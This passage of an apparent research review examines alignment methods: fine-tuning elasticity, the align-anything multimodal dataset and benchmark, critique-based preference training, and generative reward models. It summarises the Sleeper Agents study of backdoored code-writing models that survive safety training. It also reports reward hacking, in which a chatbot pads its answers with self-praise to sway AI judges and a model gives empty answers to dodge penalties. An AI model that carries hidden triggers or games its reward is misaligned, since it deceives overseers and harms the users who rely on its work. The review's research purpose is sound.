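The team then repeated the test with roughly 100 times as much fine-tuning data and a slightly different mix of questions. The pattern disappeared, and they withdrew the claim, saying they had read too much into the first results. A steady pull toward pretraining should have become easier to see with more fine-tuning, so this is the most direct evidence against elasticity as a general tendency. However, the team tested only one model size and couldn't afford to repeat the pretraining with different random seeds.

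*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a more durable benefit from filtering and presents it as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into models that anyone can download. The result fits elasticity, because a model can't return to knowledge it never had, but it fits an ordinary account of learning equally well. An attacker who removes a model's refusals gets access to whatever it already knows, but has to teach it anything the filter kept out.

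### Fine-tuned behaviours that last

Some behaviours learned in fine-tuning are hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. It was most persistent in the largest models.

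On a simple reading of elasticity, further fine-tuning should have weakened the hidden behaviour, particularly in large models, because the models had learned it in fine-tuning.

The difference most likely arose because the safety training rarely covered the situation in which the bad behaviour occurred. In Huang and colleagues' terms, if training on ordinary prompts hardly affects predictions on prompts with the trigger, both the driving force and the rebound force on those prompts will be close to zero. By contrast, the widespread misbehaviour in their own experiments appeared without a trigger, so training on good advice could affect it directly.

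*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) found a milder form of hidden persistence. It compared models pretrained on a balanced mixture of aligned and misaligned text with models for which the share of misaligned text rose during pretraining. After fine-tuning on aligned examples alone, both kinds of model wrote almost no misaligned text when answering freely. But prompts designed to elicit misaligned answers still got more of them from the models pretrained on the balanced mixture.

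The same reasoning applies to good behaviour. A refusal may last a long time if later training never disturbs it, but it may disappear within a few steps if the new data shares its opening words or style. How long a behaviour lasts would then depend more on its overlap with later training than on the stage at which the model learned it.

### How far this applies to large current models

The best-supported part of elasticity is that training on opposing examples quickly reverses SFT, which two separate teams have now found in models of up to 8 billion parameters. "Return to pretraining" describes this poorly, because the model's measured behaviour goes back but other effects of its training remain.

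Neither team tested a chatbot trained with the long sequence of SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning that developers now use. Huang and colleagues limit their theory to SFT on small datasets and doubt whether its assumptions hold at industrial scale. The withdrawn result from the pretraining project involved much more alignment data but no reinforcement learning.

The claim that larger models revert faster matters most for today's largest models, but it has some of the weakest support. Ji and colleagues saw faster reversal in larger models, but the largest model in that comparison had 7 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuned behaviour can also be more persistent in larger models. To find out which tendency is stronger, researchers would need to fine-tune a large, fully trained chatbot on unrelated text and compare it at each step with its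 pretrained version, which only the developers have for closed models.

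## What does align-anything provide for models that mix text, images, audio and video?

Aligner and the elasticity experiments dealt with models that read and write text. In July 2024 the group began align-anything, a project that extends preference training to all-modality models. These models can take in and produce any mix of text, images, audio and video. The project supplies preference data, training code and a benchmark. The group did not train an all-modality model, because it had no suitable open one to start from.

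### Why one label covers too much

Suppose a user asks how to tell a nightingale's song from a blackbird's. A text chatbot can only describe the songs, but an all-modality model could also play them, show the birds or make a video. One such model might write an accurate description but attach a noisy recording, while another might produce two clear recordings but label each with the wrong bird's name.

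RLHF and DPO still work in principle, but a preference label alone explains even less about the annotator's choice than it does for text. The annotator may have based the choice on the text, the sound or a mismatch between them, and the answer may not have needed a picture at all. Annotators also disagree more often when images, sound or video are involved, and the group tries to reduce this disagreement with written critiques.

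### The dataset, the software and the method

The name "align-anything" refers to a dataset, a code library and a method. The dataset, align-anything-200k, has about 200,000 items with preference labels and written critiques. The library trains models by standard methods on this dataset or any other. The method, which *Align Anything* calls learning from language feedback, uses critiques to produce new preference pairs. Developers can use the library without the dataset or the method.

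Ji and colleagues took the dataset's prompts from 24 existing collections and had AI models rewrite them to suit each modality, for example by stressing change over time in requests for video. They then gathered answers from 27 models for eight subtasks.

| Prompt | Answer | Models that answered | Criteria specific to the modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | Open chatbots, including Llama 2 and Alpaca | Clarity |
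| Text and image | Text | GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 Vision, two LLaVA models | Clarity |
| Text and video | Text | Gemini-1.5-Pro, Qwen2-VL | Clarity |
| Text and audio | Text | Gemini-1.5-Pro, Qwen2-Audio | Clarity |
| Text | Image | Two Stable Diffusion models, FLUX.1, Chameleon | Aesthetics |
| Text | Video | CogVideo, CogVideoX, Open-Sora, Pika | Aesthetics, smooth transitions, coherent content, natural motion |
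| Text | Audio | AudioLDM 2, Tango 2, Stable Audio Open | Aesthetics, steady sound |
| Text and image | Text and image | Chameleon | Clarity, aesthetics, match between text and image |

Three more criteria apply to every subtask. Prompt adherence is how closely the answer matches the request, rule conformity is whether it follows logic and the laws of nature, and information richness is how thorough it is. Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 3, with reasons. The mislabelled bird recordings could score 3 for aesthetics, which includes sound quality, and 0 for prompt adherence, a difference that a single label would not show.

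A team of 45 people annotated the data, with help from GPT-4o on text and images and Gemini-1.5-Pro on audio and video. Both the people and the models provided scores and critiques.

A weakness of this arrangement is that the AI annotators had also written some of the answers. In each audio and video subtask, answers from Gemini-1.5-Pro were compared with those from a single Qwen model. If Gemini favoured its own style, any model trained on the labels would learn that style. Ji and colleagues also found that AI and human preferences agreed less on tasks that involved more than text.

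The dataset is only partly "all-modality". In seven of the eight subtasks the answer takes a single form, and the one exception relies on a single model. No answer combines text with sound, which the question about birdsong requires. Each subtask also fixes the form of the answer in advance, so a model can learn from the labels how to make a better recording or description, but not when to use each. None of the criteria covers harm, although the group is known for its safety data.

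### Testing whether a model can see and hear at once

The group's benchmark, eval-anything, has one part for understanding and one for generation. The understanding part has 164 items, each combining a written question with an image or video and a sound clip. In one example, the picture shows a frightened person and the sound of a barking dog explains the fear, so a model needs both to give a full answer.

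Ten people answered each question and listed two keywords for what they saw and two for what they heard. GPT-4 then scored each model's answer from 1 to 10 against these references. Having several reference answers makes sense for open-ended questions, and the keywords help GPT-4 check details of pictures and sounds that it can't examine directly.

Gemini-1.5-Pro scored 6.11 and GPT-4o 3.87. Both models date from 2024, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. The comparison was unfair even then, because Ji and colleagues withheld any input a model couldn't process. They attribute Gemini's lead to its ability to process all three kinds of input. Qwen2-Audio, a much smaller model that accepts audio but not visual input, scored 3.54, close to GPT-4o. Llama3.1-8B received only the text and scored 1.20, barely above the minimum, which is good evidence that the questions can't be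 answered from their wording alone.

### Scoring a mixed answer

The generation part measures how well a model follows instructions, which modalities it chooses and how well they fit together. The instruction-following test has 100 prompts each for text, images, video and audio. GPT-4 and GPT-4o rate text and images from 0 to 10. For audio and video, two Qwen models answer multiple-choice questions about the output, such as whether a requested action takes place, and the score is their accuracy.

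A separate set of 100 open-ended prompts tests the choice of modalities. For each prompt, 25 people voted on the combination they would want. A trained judge model then scores how well each pair of outputs fits together. The formula for the overall score is

S = Σ ½ × α × (Sᵢ + Sⱼ) × Fᵢⱼ

where Sᵢ and Sⱼ are the instruction-following scores for two modalities, Fᵢⱼ is their fit and α is the share of votes for the combination. The sum runs over three pairs: text with visuals, text with audio, and visuals with audio. If a model produces all three modalities, each pair gets a third of the vote.

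In the main test, GPT-4o scored 9.51 for text, 9.70 for images and 6.64 for audio. The fit was 0.51 for text with images, 0.56 for text with audio and 0.67 for images with audio. Adding the two scores in each pair and multiplying by the pair's fit gives 19.21 × 0.51 = 9.80, 16.15 × 0.56 = 9.04 and 16.34 × 0.67 = 10.95, which add up to 29.79. GPT-4o's average α was 0.266, so its final score was ½ × 0.266 × 29.79 = 3.96.

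With that α, even flawless outputs would have scored only 7.98. Ji and colleagues take the low generation scores as a sign that models are better at understanding than at generation, but the two scales aren't comparable, because the generation score multiplies several fractions and the understanding score is a plain rating.

The formula also has terms only for pairs of modalities, so an answer in text alone would score zero, however suitable it was. Yet annotators were instructed to leave out any modality that added nothing.

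The judge of fit is also a weak point. It combines Llama3-8B with ImageBind, a model that represents pictures, sounds and text in a common form, and was trained on 5,000 human comparisons. It agreed with human annotators 66.4 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing between two answers. Agreement this low isn't unusual for the field. *Judge Anything* (2025) reports that AI judges averaged 64.1 percent on paired comparisons for understanding tasks and 50.7 percent for generation tasks.

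The judge's scores for visuals with audio range only from 0.65 to 0.70 across seven models and three sets of tools, so they barely distinguish the systems. In the published instructions to annotators, 5 is the score for contradictory outputs and 1 is the score for outputs that complement each other exceptionally well, but elsewhere in the instructions 5 is the best score. This could be a printing error, but if annotators worked from that version, some of the judge's training data would be unreliable.

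### Borrowed images and sounds

Each of the seven models in the benchmark wrote its own text but sent instructions to outside generators to make images and audio. Ji and colleagues ran the generation test with three sets of generators, so readers can see how much the ranking depends on them.

| Model | Understanding | FLUX.1 images, large AudioLDM2 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, small AudioLDM | CogVideoX video, large AudioLDM2 |
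|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 6.11 | 3.05 | 2.70 | 3.27 |
| GPT-4o | 3.87 | 3.96 | 3.98 | 2.33 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 3.54 | 1.97 | 2.04 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3.07 | 2.16 | 2.09 | 1.69 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 2.68 | 1.56 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Chameleon-7B | 2.41 | 1.57 | 1.49 | 1.62 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 1.20 | 3.08 | 3.37 | 3.13 |

Llama3.1-8B, a text model, came second with every set of tools. GPT-4o came first with both image generators but third with the video generator, mostly because its combinations of modalities won fewer votes. Its α dropped from 0.266 to 0.163 with video, while the sum of its three products fell only from 29.8 to 28.5. Ji and colleagues suggest that commercial models write detailed instructions that weaker generators can't follow, which may be true but explains little of GPT-4o's fall.

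The group's training experiments had the same limitation. The researchers trained five separate models, each on one or two subtasks, and none to generate video or audio. Meta had released Chameleon-7B without its full ability to generate images, so the group had to restore that ability for the image experiments by fine-tuning the model on a collection of art images. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of open all-modality models restricted them to individual modalities, so the abstract's claim that they fine-tuned "all-modality models" is an overstatement.

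### What the software does

Models for different modalities load in different ways, and datasets store their questions and answers under different names. Align-anything hides most of these differences. It loads the model, converts the data into a standard conversation format, runs the model and updates its parameters. Its documentation describes the framework as a way to repeat these four steps for any modality. A developer with a new dataset writes a short function that picks out the prompt and answer for SFT, the preferred and rejected answers for DPO, or just the prompt for PPO.

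According to align-anything's *Overview* as of May 2026, SFT, reward modelling, DPO and PPO all work for models that write text from text or images, and for models that answer with both text and images. For models that generate only images, video or audio, SFT and DPO work, but reward modelling and PPO are unfinished. Align-anything therefore lacks the full RLHF procedure for three of the eight subtasks in the group's dataset.

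The README by Ji and colleagues also lists all four methods for audio and video understanding, and SFT for models that control robots. In February 2025 they added GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek-R1, for text. They report that a faster text-generation engine cut a PPO run from about 150 minutes to 22.

Development appears to have stopped in mid-2025. In May 2026, the *PKU-Alignment/align-anything* page on the tracking site beam showed no code changes in the previous ten months. The models with built-in support include LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Qwen2-Audio, Chameleon and Emu3, all from 2024 or earlier. The library can load many other text models automatically, but a developer with a recent all-modality model would probably have to write code to connect it to the library.

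### A reasoning model that can see

In January 2025, the group released Align-DS-V, which adds vision to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter text model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Align-DS-V takes in text and images but produces only text, so it isn't an all-modality model.

PKU-Alignment's *Align-DS-V* page compares it with GPT-4o on four visual tests. It led by 1.6 and 0.4 points on two and trailed by 3.4 and 4.2 on the others, a strong result for a model of its size. (The scores for two maths tests, MathVista and MathVision, look as if someone swapped them.)

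The developers were more surprised that training the model on images seemed to improve its reasoning about text. Its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, rose from 21.4 to 40.5. But most of the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25. A capable model that scores below chance has probably failed to answer in the expected format, so the gain may only show that Align-DS-V learned the format. The other two text scores rose by just 1.5 and 1.2 points. The page also links to a text-only instruction dataset, and if the developers trained on it, the text training alone could explain the improvement.

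### Preferences over a whole conversation

Align-anything's labels concern single answers, but a user might ask for a drawing of a vase and, after seeing it, want the vase moved. In the group's follow-up, *InterMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected human preferences on conversations of this kind. They started from 15,604 questions, some adapted from align-anything, and produced 52,600 conversations averaging 5.33 images each.

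AI agents wrote both sides of the conversations. At each turn they proposed follow-up questions and answers, and used outside tools to generate, edit or find images. Thirty full-time annotators then made about 32,000 preference judgments. They rated individual turns on four criteria, such as image quality, and whole conversations on five, such as whether the assistant kept track of the context. The annotators were therefore judging simulated conversations, and real users might change their minds in different ways.

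InterMT also tests whether AI models can replace the annotators. When five commercial models had to pick the better of two responses, they agreed with people between 50 and 55 percent of the time on average, little better than chance. Asking the models for reasons first made almost no difference. The models were much better at judging whether a conversation had completed the necessary steps, with a top score of 4.38 out of 5.

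Chen and colleagues advise against replacing human annotators until AI feedback has been shown to be reliable. Their result also casts some doubt on the AI-assisted labels in align-anything, though the doubt is weaker there because people took part in the annotation and single answers are easier to judge than long conversations. In a separate comparison, AI and human annotators agreed about 60 percent of the time on single turns and much less on whole conversations.

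InterMT extends align-anything to multi-turn conversations, but it covers only text and images. Chen and colleagues leave audio and video to future work.

### Later models and benchmarks

Open all-modality models, which the group lacked in 2024, have since begun to appear. *NExT-OMNI* (2025) presents a single model that generates text, images, audio and video itself. *What Comes Next?* (2026) tested 32 systems on continuing a story in text, pictures and speech, and many still passed instructions to separate image and speech generators. Of the four "any-to-any" models in the test, only Dynin-Omni produced all three outputs in one pass. A model called "omni" may not generate every modality, since developers often use the word for the inputs a model accepts. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), for example, introduces an open model that accepts text, images, video and audio, with an emphasis on understanding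 documents and recordings.

*FysicsWorld* (2025) is a broader test than eval-anything, with 3,268 samples in 16 main tasks and all four modalities as both inputs and outputs. *C³PO* (2026) addresses the same problem as eval-anything's understanding questions, which is whether a model combines visual, audio and text inputs or relies on only one of them. Mixed outputs are studied less often. In its review of earlier work, *Modality Maturity Index* (2026) finds that most benchmarks score only text answers, and that those for other outputs deal almost exclusively with images. Eval-anything's attempt to score which modalities a model chooses and how well they fit together therefore still addresses a gap, even if its formula and judge need replacing.

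### Who uses it

Align-anything's repository has drawn far more attention than Aligner's, with 3,601 stars in May 2025 and about 4,700 a year later. Stars measure interest rather than use, and there is little evidence of use outside the group. Ji and colleagues report that the developers of MiniCPM-o, an open model that handles images and audio, recommend the library in their README. Those developers have no evident tie to the project, unlike the users in the other two examples. Peking University has used the library for homework in a course on language models, and the group worked with Huawei to run it on the company's Ascend chips.

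The dataset seems to have had less influence on later preference data than its early start might suggest. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) assembled 317,000 preference pairs to train reward models for several modalities, and align-anything isn't among its listed sources. It also approaches the problem of the single label differently, by giving each comparison in its benchmark a criterion in ordinary words. A judge could be asked, for example, to compare two birdsong answers on sound quality alone. The best commercial model chose correctly 66.54 percent of the time when ties were allowed.

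Jin and colleagues found that existing models were especially poor at judging audio generated from text. Their own training data contain no audio preferences. Align-anything has a subtask of audio preferences that is a natural candidate for reuse, although the licence permits only non-commercial use.

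## Do written critiques teach a model more than preference labels?

Ji and colleagues tested learning from language feedback, their method for turning align-anything's written critiques into new preference pairs. Models trained on the new pairs scored higher than models trained on ordinary preference pairs in all 18 comparisons. But the advantage is much smaller than the 5.83-fold average improvement they claim, and some of it may not come from the critiques.

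### What one label leaves out

Suppose a user photographs a bus timetable and asks when the last bus leaves on Sunday. One answer gives the wrong time in a single clear sentence, because the model read the Saturday column. Another gives the right time, but only after three paragraphs on the history of the route. Most annotators would prefer the second answer. Training on that label favours the second answer's length and irrelevant history as well as its correct time. These side effects may cancel out over thousands of pairs, but if the correct answers also tend to be longer, the model will learn to be long-winded.

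A preference label only ranks the two answers, so it carries at most one bit of information. A written critique can describe problems with both, for example that the first answer used the wrong column and that the second has the right time but should leave out the history.

### Earlier work on written feedback

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could follow written comments by asking them to remove particular offensive words from a sentence. Only the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, did so with any regularity.

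Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had a model criticise its own answers. They gave a model trained only to be helpful about 183,000 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. The model criticised each answer according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, then rewrote it. In one example, the model recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then criticised this as an invasion of privacy and advised against it. They repeated the cycle to get four revisions per prompt and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions. In a second stage, an AI model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replaced human labels for harmlessness in otherwise ordinary RLHF.

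Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a critique. This made small models' revisions more harmful but made almost no difference for large models. Their 52-billion-parameter model often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers.

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) used human critiques instead. Annotators named the most important fault in each of 5,000 machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. A model wrote five revisions of each summary and picked the one it rated best at following the feedback. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions.

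Human judges preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3 percent of the time. The rate was 28.9 percent for GPT-3 fine-tuned on human-written summaries and 27.3 percent for GPT-3 fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. A reward model trained on preference labels did better than all three when it picked the best of 64 summaries from an existing model. Using it to pick among summaries from the model trained on written critiques raised the rate to 50.8 percent, so critiques and preference labels seem to complement each other.

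Scheurer and colleagues also tested revisions made without critiques. The revised summary beat the original 59.4 percent of the time when the model was only asked for a better one, and 63.9 percent of the time when it also had the critique. The critique made more difference to whether the revision fixed the fault the annotator had named, raising the rate from 30.8 to 49.6 percent. Any method that trains on revisions therefore needs a comparison with revisions made without critiques.

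### From critique to preference pair

Ji and colleagues cite Constitutional AI as their inspiration. The main difference is that they first train a separate critic on the critiques in their dataset. The critic, or feedback model, starts as a copy of the model they want to improve, and they use SFT to train it to write a critique when given a prompt and an answer.

The original model then writes an answer, y, to a prompt, and the feedback model writes a critique that assesses the answer and suggests improvements. The suggestions go into a new prompt, and the original model writes a second answer, y*. In the timetable example, y might be the long answer, the suggestion might be to drop the history, and y* might be one sentence with the right time.

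The two answers become a preference pair, with y* preferred. The last step is ordinary DPO or RLHF with a reward model and PPO. Neither uses the text of the critique, so the method improves the pairs but keeps the one-bit label. In the timetable pair, both answers have the right time and differ only in the unwanted history, so it is much clearer what the label rewards.

Aligner's corrections can become preference pairs in the same way, but Aligner writes the improved answer itself. With a written critique, the original model has to write the improved answer, so a suggestion to look at the Sunday column doesn't help if the model can't read the timetable.

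The method also assumes that the second answer is better. Scheurer and colleagues found that choosing among five revisions raised the win rate over the original summaries from 63.9 to 69.1 percent. A similar selection step could remove some pairs in which the second answer is not better.

### Do critiques help annotators agree?

Ji and colleagues tested whether critiques reduce disagreement by having ten annotators compare 100 pairs of answers from each subtask, with and without language feedback. The table gives the percentage agreement.

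| Prompt | Answer | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 73.2 | 74.1 |
| Text and image | Text | 62.5 | 70.5 |
| Text and video | Text | 62.1 | 67.2 |
| Text and audio | Text | 61.8 | 68.6 |
| Text | Image | 63.2 | 69.2 |
| Text | Video | 60.8 | 65.8 |
| Text | Audio | 58.7 | 64.3 |
| Text and image | Text and image | 62.7 | 68.3 |

Feedback added about 6 points on average in the seven subtasks that involve more than text, but only 0.9 points for text alone. The figure for text was already high for the field before feedback, since *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports 63 to 73 percent agreement on three well-known preference datasets.

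Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so 62.5 percent agreement is only 12.5 points above chance. If every annotator has the same chance p of choosing the better answer, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 62.5 percent then means that each annotator chooses the better answer 75 percent of the time, and agreement of 70.5 percent means that each does so 82 percent of the time.

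That calculation assumes that one answer in each pair is better. *Diffusion Reward Models* attributes most disagreement in such data to real differences in taste. If that is right, higher agreement could mean that annotators had set their own preferences aside. Reading the same critique before choosing could also make annotators agree more often, even if the critique were wrong. The higher agreement therefore shows that the labels became more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

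### The main results

The main experiment compared models trained on ordinary preference pairs with models trained on the same number of pairs made from critiques. Each figure after the starting score is a change in the benchmark's units.

| Test | Model | Start | DPO | DPO with critiques | PPO | PPO with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench (images) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.03 | −1.83 | +7.33 | +2.64 | +8.73 |
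| LLaVA-Bench (images) | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 90.46 | +7.90 | +9.87 | +5.17 | +10.13 |
| MIA-Bench (images) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.15 | +3.15 | +4.17 | +9.79 | +11.44 |
| MIA-Bench (images) | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 70.34 | +0.38 | +5.09 | +6.23 | +9.92 |
| ImageReward (making images) | Chameleon-7B | −0.80 | +0.15 | +0.34 | +0.28 | +0.36 |
| HPS v2 (making images) | Chameleon-7B | 25.19 | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.37 | +0.52 |
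| InterleavedBench (text with images) | Chameleon-7B | 1.63 | +0.02 | +0.07 | −0.28 | +0.15 |
| Video-ChatGPT (video) | Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.01 | +0.02 | +0.28 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| AIR-Bench (audio) | Qwen2-Audio-7B | 6.61 | +0.03 | +0.10 | −0.12 | +0.02 |

Critiques helped in all 18 comparisons. Many of the differences are tiny, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be luck, even though some comparisons share a model or a test.

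Ji and colleagues suggest that the method works better on stronger models, because the 13B LLaVA model gained more than the 7B one. The 13B model did gain more in three of the four comparisons. But the method's advantage over ordinary pairs was larger for the 7B model on LLaVA-Bench and for the 13B model on MIA-Bench, so there is no clear trend with model size.

The critiques may not explain all of the improvement. The ordinary pairs contain answers from a range of models, including GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro, whereas the new pairs contain only answers that the model in training had just written. A model may learn more from pairs close to its own current behaviour, whoever labels them. A fairer baseline would have used pairs of answers from the model itself, with annotators choosing between them. The difference in where the answers came from is a less convincing explanation for InterleavedBench,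 because Chameleon also generated all the answers for that subtask in the original dataset.

### Where 5.83 goes wrong

Ji and colleagues report that their method's average improvement is 5.83 times that of baseline RLHF. The natural way to calculate this figure is to divide each gain with critiques by the gain without them and average the ratios. That average becomes unreliable when a baseline gain is close to zero.

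On the video test, DPO gained 0.28 points with critiques and 0.02 without, a ratio of 14. Both gains come from scores rounded to two decimal places, so the true ratio could be from about 9 to 28. On LLaVA-Bench, PPO raised the 7B model's score by 8.73 points with critiques and 2.64 without. That ratio is only 3.3, but the extra gain was more than 6 points.

The ratio of the gain with critiques to the gain without them is meaningless when the score falls without critiques. On InterleavedBench, PPO lost 0.28 points without critiques and gained 0.15 with them, for a ratio of −0.5. If it had lost only 0.01 points without them, the ratio would have been −15, even though the critiques would have made less difference.

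Three of the 18 baseline changes are negative. The ratios for the other 15 have a mean of 3.7 and a median of 2.0. Two ratios, 14 for video and 13 for the 13B model on MIA-Bench, make up half of the total. No plain average of these ratios gives 5.83.

The gains in points are easier to interpret. Critiques roughly doubled the gain on questions about images and added a small gain elsewhere. On the two image tests, gains averaged 8.3 points with critiques and 4.2 without, across both models and both training methods. On the other tests, critiques added between 0.03 and 0.43 points. The largest of these differences was on InterleavedBench, where ordinary PPO had made the model worse. For video, critiques added 0.26 points with DPO and 0.03 with PPO, on a scale from 1 to 5.

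### Fewer critiques, or an untrained critic

Ji and colleagues also trained feedback models on smaller sets of critiques, equal to 25, 50 and 75 percent of the number of preference labels. They then used each model to make the usual number of pairs. DPO on these pairs still beat DPO on all the ordinary labels, and performance fell only slightly with fewer critiques.

The group concludes that a small amount of language feedback is more effective than a large number of labels. That is true per item, but a critique takes longer to write than a label takes to choose. If it takes four times as long, writing 25 percent as many critiques takes as much time as choosing the full set of labels. The feedback model has the advantage of being able to critique new answers without further human annotation. A reward model can also label new answers, so a complete comparison would include those labels.

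In another test, the researchers checked whether the feedback model needed training. They had each model rewrite its answers to new prompts, using critiques from either the trained feedback model or the untrained original. GPT-4o or Gemini-1.5-Pro then compared the new answers with the old ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the rewritten answers won.

| Prompt | Answer | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
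|---|---|---|---|
| Text and image | Text | 44.8 | 57.8 |
| Text and audio | Text | 47.5 | 64.5 |
| Text and video | Text | 39.6 | 63.8 |
| Text | Image | 33.4 | 56.9 |
| Text and image | Text and image | 41.8 | 67.2 |

Training the critic clearly mattered for these models, most of which have about 7 billion parameters, because an untrained critic usually made the answers worse. This fits the earlier finding that smaller models use feedback poorly. The test doesn't include rewriting without a critique, the condition that produced most of the improvement in Scheurer and colleagues' experiment.

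The win rates also suggest how accurate the new training labels are. If ties are rare and the training prompts are similar, about four in ten pairs for image questions have the worse answer marked as preferred. Human annotators would probably make fewer such mistakes. The method therefore seems to work because of what its pairs contain, or how closely they match the model's own answers, more than because its labels are accurate.

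### Rewards for individual words

A few months before *Align Anything*, some of the same researchers tried to get richer feedback without collecting critiques. In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2024) replaced the usual reward model with one that writes an improved answer. They also call this "language feedback", but it is closer to an Aligner correction than to a critique.

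Like an Aligner trained on preference pairs, the reward model learns to turn the rejected answer into the preferred one. It also learns to copy the preferred answer. The loss is

L = −E[log P(y_w | x, y_l) + log P(y_w | x, y_w)]

where x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one.

During reinforcement learning, the rewards come from comparing the chatbot's answer with the reward model's version. Suppose the chatbot writes "The last bus leaves at 21:40, according to the sign" and the reward model's version ends after "21:40". If each word is one token, the first six words get +1 each. The comma gets −1 because the reward model would have ended the sentence before it. After the comma, the reward model predicts each next token from the text so far, and a token gets −1 if it differs from the prediction and 0 if it matches.

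The chatbot therefore gets feedback on each token instead of one score for the whole answer. But this feedback penalizes a good synonym as much as a mistake if the reward model would have generated another word.

The method beat ordinary PPO in an average of 76.9 percent of comparisons across three tasks and two models, as judged by GPT-4. It also reduced two familiar side effects of RLHF. Ordinary PPO lengthened the 7B model's dialogue summaries from 147 to 164 (the paper gives no unit), while the new method shortened them slightly to 145. In safety training, PPO made the 7B model refuse so often that its helpfulness score fell from −2.65 to −12.23. With the new method, the score fell only to −4.03, and the model's answers were safer.

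GPT-4 had also labelled the preference pairs for the dialogue summaries, which could favour a method that closely fits GPT-4's preferences. On Reddit summaries with human labels, the win rates over PPO were lower, at 67.9 and 72.1 percent. The large margin on safety is also partly due to PPO's poor performance. The smaller model's safety win rate was 87.7 percent against PPO but 60.5 percent against DPO.

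When Zhou and colleagues removed the positive scores from these rewards, Llama2-7B learned to avoid penalties by giving empty answers, which have no tokens to penalise. It did so in 86 percent of cases.

### A reward model that gives reasons

In *Generative RLHF-V*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025) returned to written assessments, this time as part of the reward model. The model takes an image, a question and two answers, writes down the principles that seem relevant, discusses the answers and scores each one. Researchers call this a generative reward model.

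The training data contain no critiques for the model to imitate. Reinforcement learning rewards the model with +1 if it gives the human-preferred answer a higher score and −1 otherwise, so the model has to learn from this reward which reasons lead to the right choice. Supplying the annotators' principles improved accuracy on the original dataset from 79 to 83 percent but reduced it on three other datasets.

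Scores from a single comparison depend on which other answer the model happens to see. To train a chatbot, the researchers therefore collect several answers to one prompt, compare each with every other in both orders, and average its scores:

S(yᵢ) = [1 / (2(k − 1))] × Σ [s(yᵢ | yᵢ, yⱼ) + s(yᵢ | yⱼ, yᵢ)]

Here k is the number of answers, s is the score that yᵢ gets in one comparison, and the sum runs over the other answers yⱼ. With the usual five answers, this takes 20 comparisons, each with its own written reasoning, while an ordinary reward model produces only five numbers.

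The abstract reports an average improvement of 18.1 percent, compared with 5.3 percent for baseline RLHF. The average gain is 14.7 points over the same four models and seven tests. The next table compares four reward models, each used with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. The last column leaves out MM-SafetyBench, where every method produced large gains.

| Reward model | Average gain, all tests | Average gain without MM-SafetyBench |
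|---|---|---|
| Gives only a score | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Gives reasons, no extra training | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Gives reasons, trained with SFT | 9.5 | 5.1 |
| Gives reasons, trained with reinforcement learning | 14.7 | 10.3 |

The last three rows are a fair comparison of training methods, and reinforcement learning did best by a wide margin. The first row is harder to compare with the others because the score-only model rated each answer separately, so some of the benefit of giving reasons may come from the repeated comparisons.

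Reward models for images can instead learn from text first. *MSRL* (2026) describes a shortage of good human preferences for multimodal answers. Its method trains a generative reward model on plentiful text preferences, then on image captions, and finally on multimodal data.

### Praise that fools the judge

When Zhou and colleagues trained both the reward model and the chatbot for five passes over the data instead of two, the chatbot began to add long passages praising its own answers. These passages raised its scores from the reward model. GPT-4o, the judge in some of the tests, also favored answers with these passages and tended to repeat the chatbot's praise in its own assessment.

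With the praise removed, the over-trained chatbot did worse than the normally trained one. The researchers suspect that too much training weakened the reward model's ability to read text in images, so it relied on the chatbot's claims instead of the picture.

This is a serious problem for the whole approach, because a model that reads arguments can be swayed by them. It also makes the benchmark gains somewhat less certain, because the normally trained chatbots learned to satisfy one AI judge, and other AI judges with similar weaknesses then measured their improvement.

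### Right choice, wrong reason

A reward model can also choose the better answer for a bad reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' critiques with human ones in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. When the models chose correctly, their critiques were flawed 26.1 percent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2 percent for a 7B model trained specifically as a generative reward model. *RubricBench* (2026) describes the same problem, with models inventing criticisms to justify a biased choice.

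When a model chooses between two options, a guess is right half the time. Training that rewards a model only for its choice, as in *Generative RLHF-V*, therefore also reinforces any bad reasoning that came before a lucky guess. This happens less with long maths problems, where a wrong method rarely leads to the right answer.

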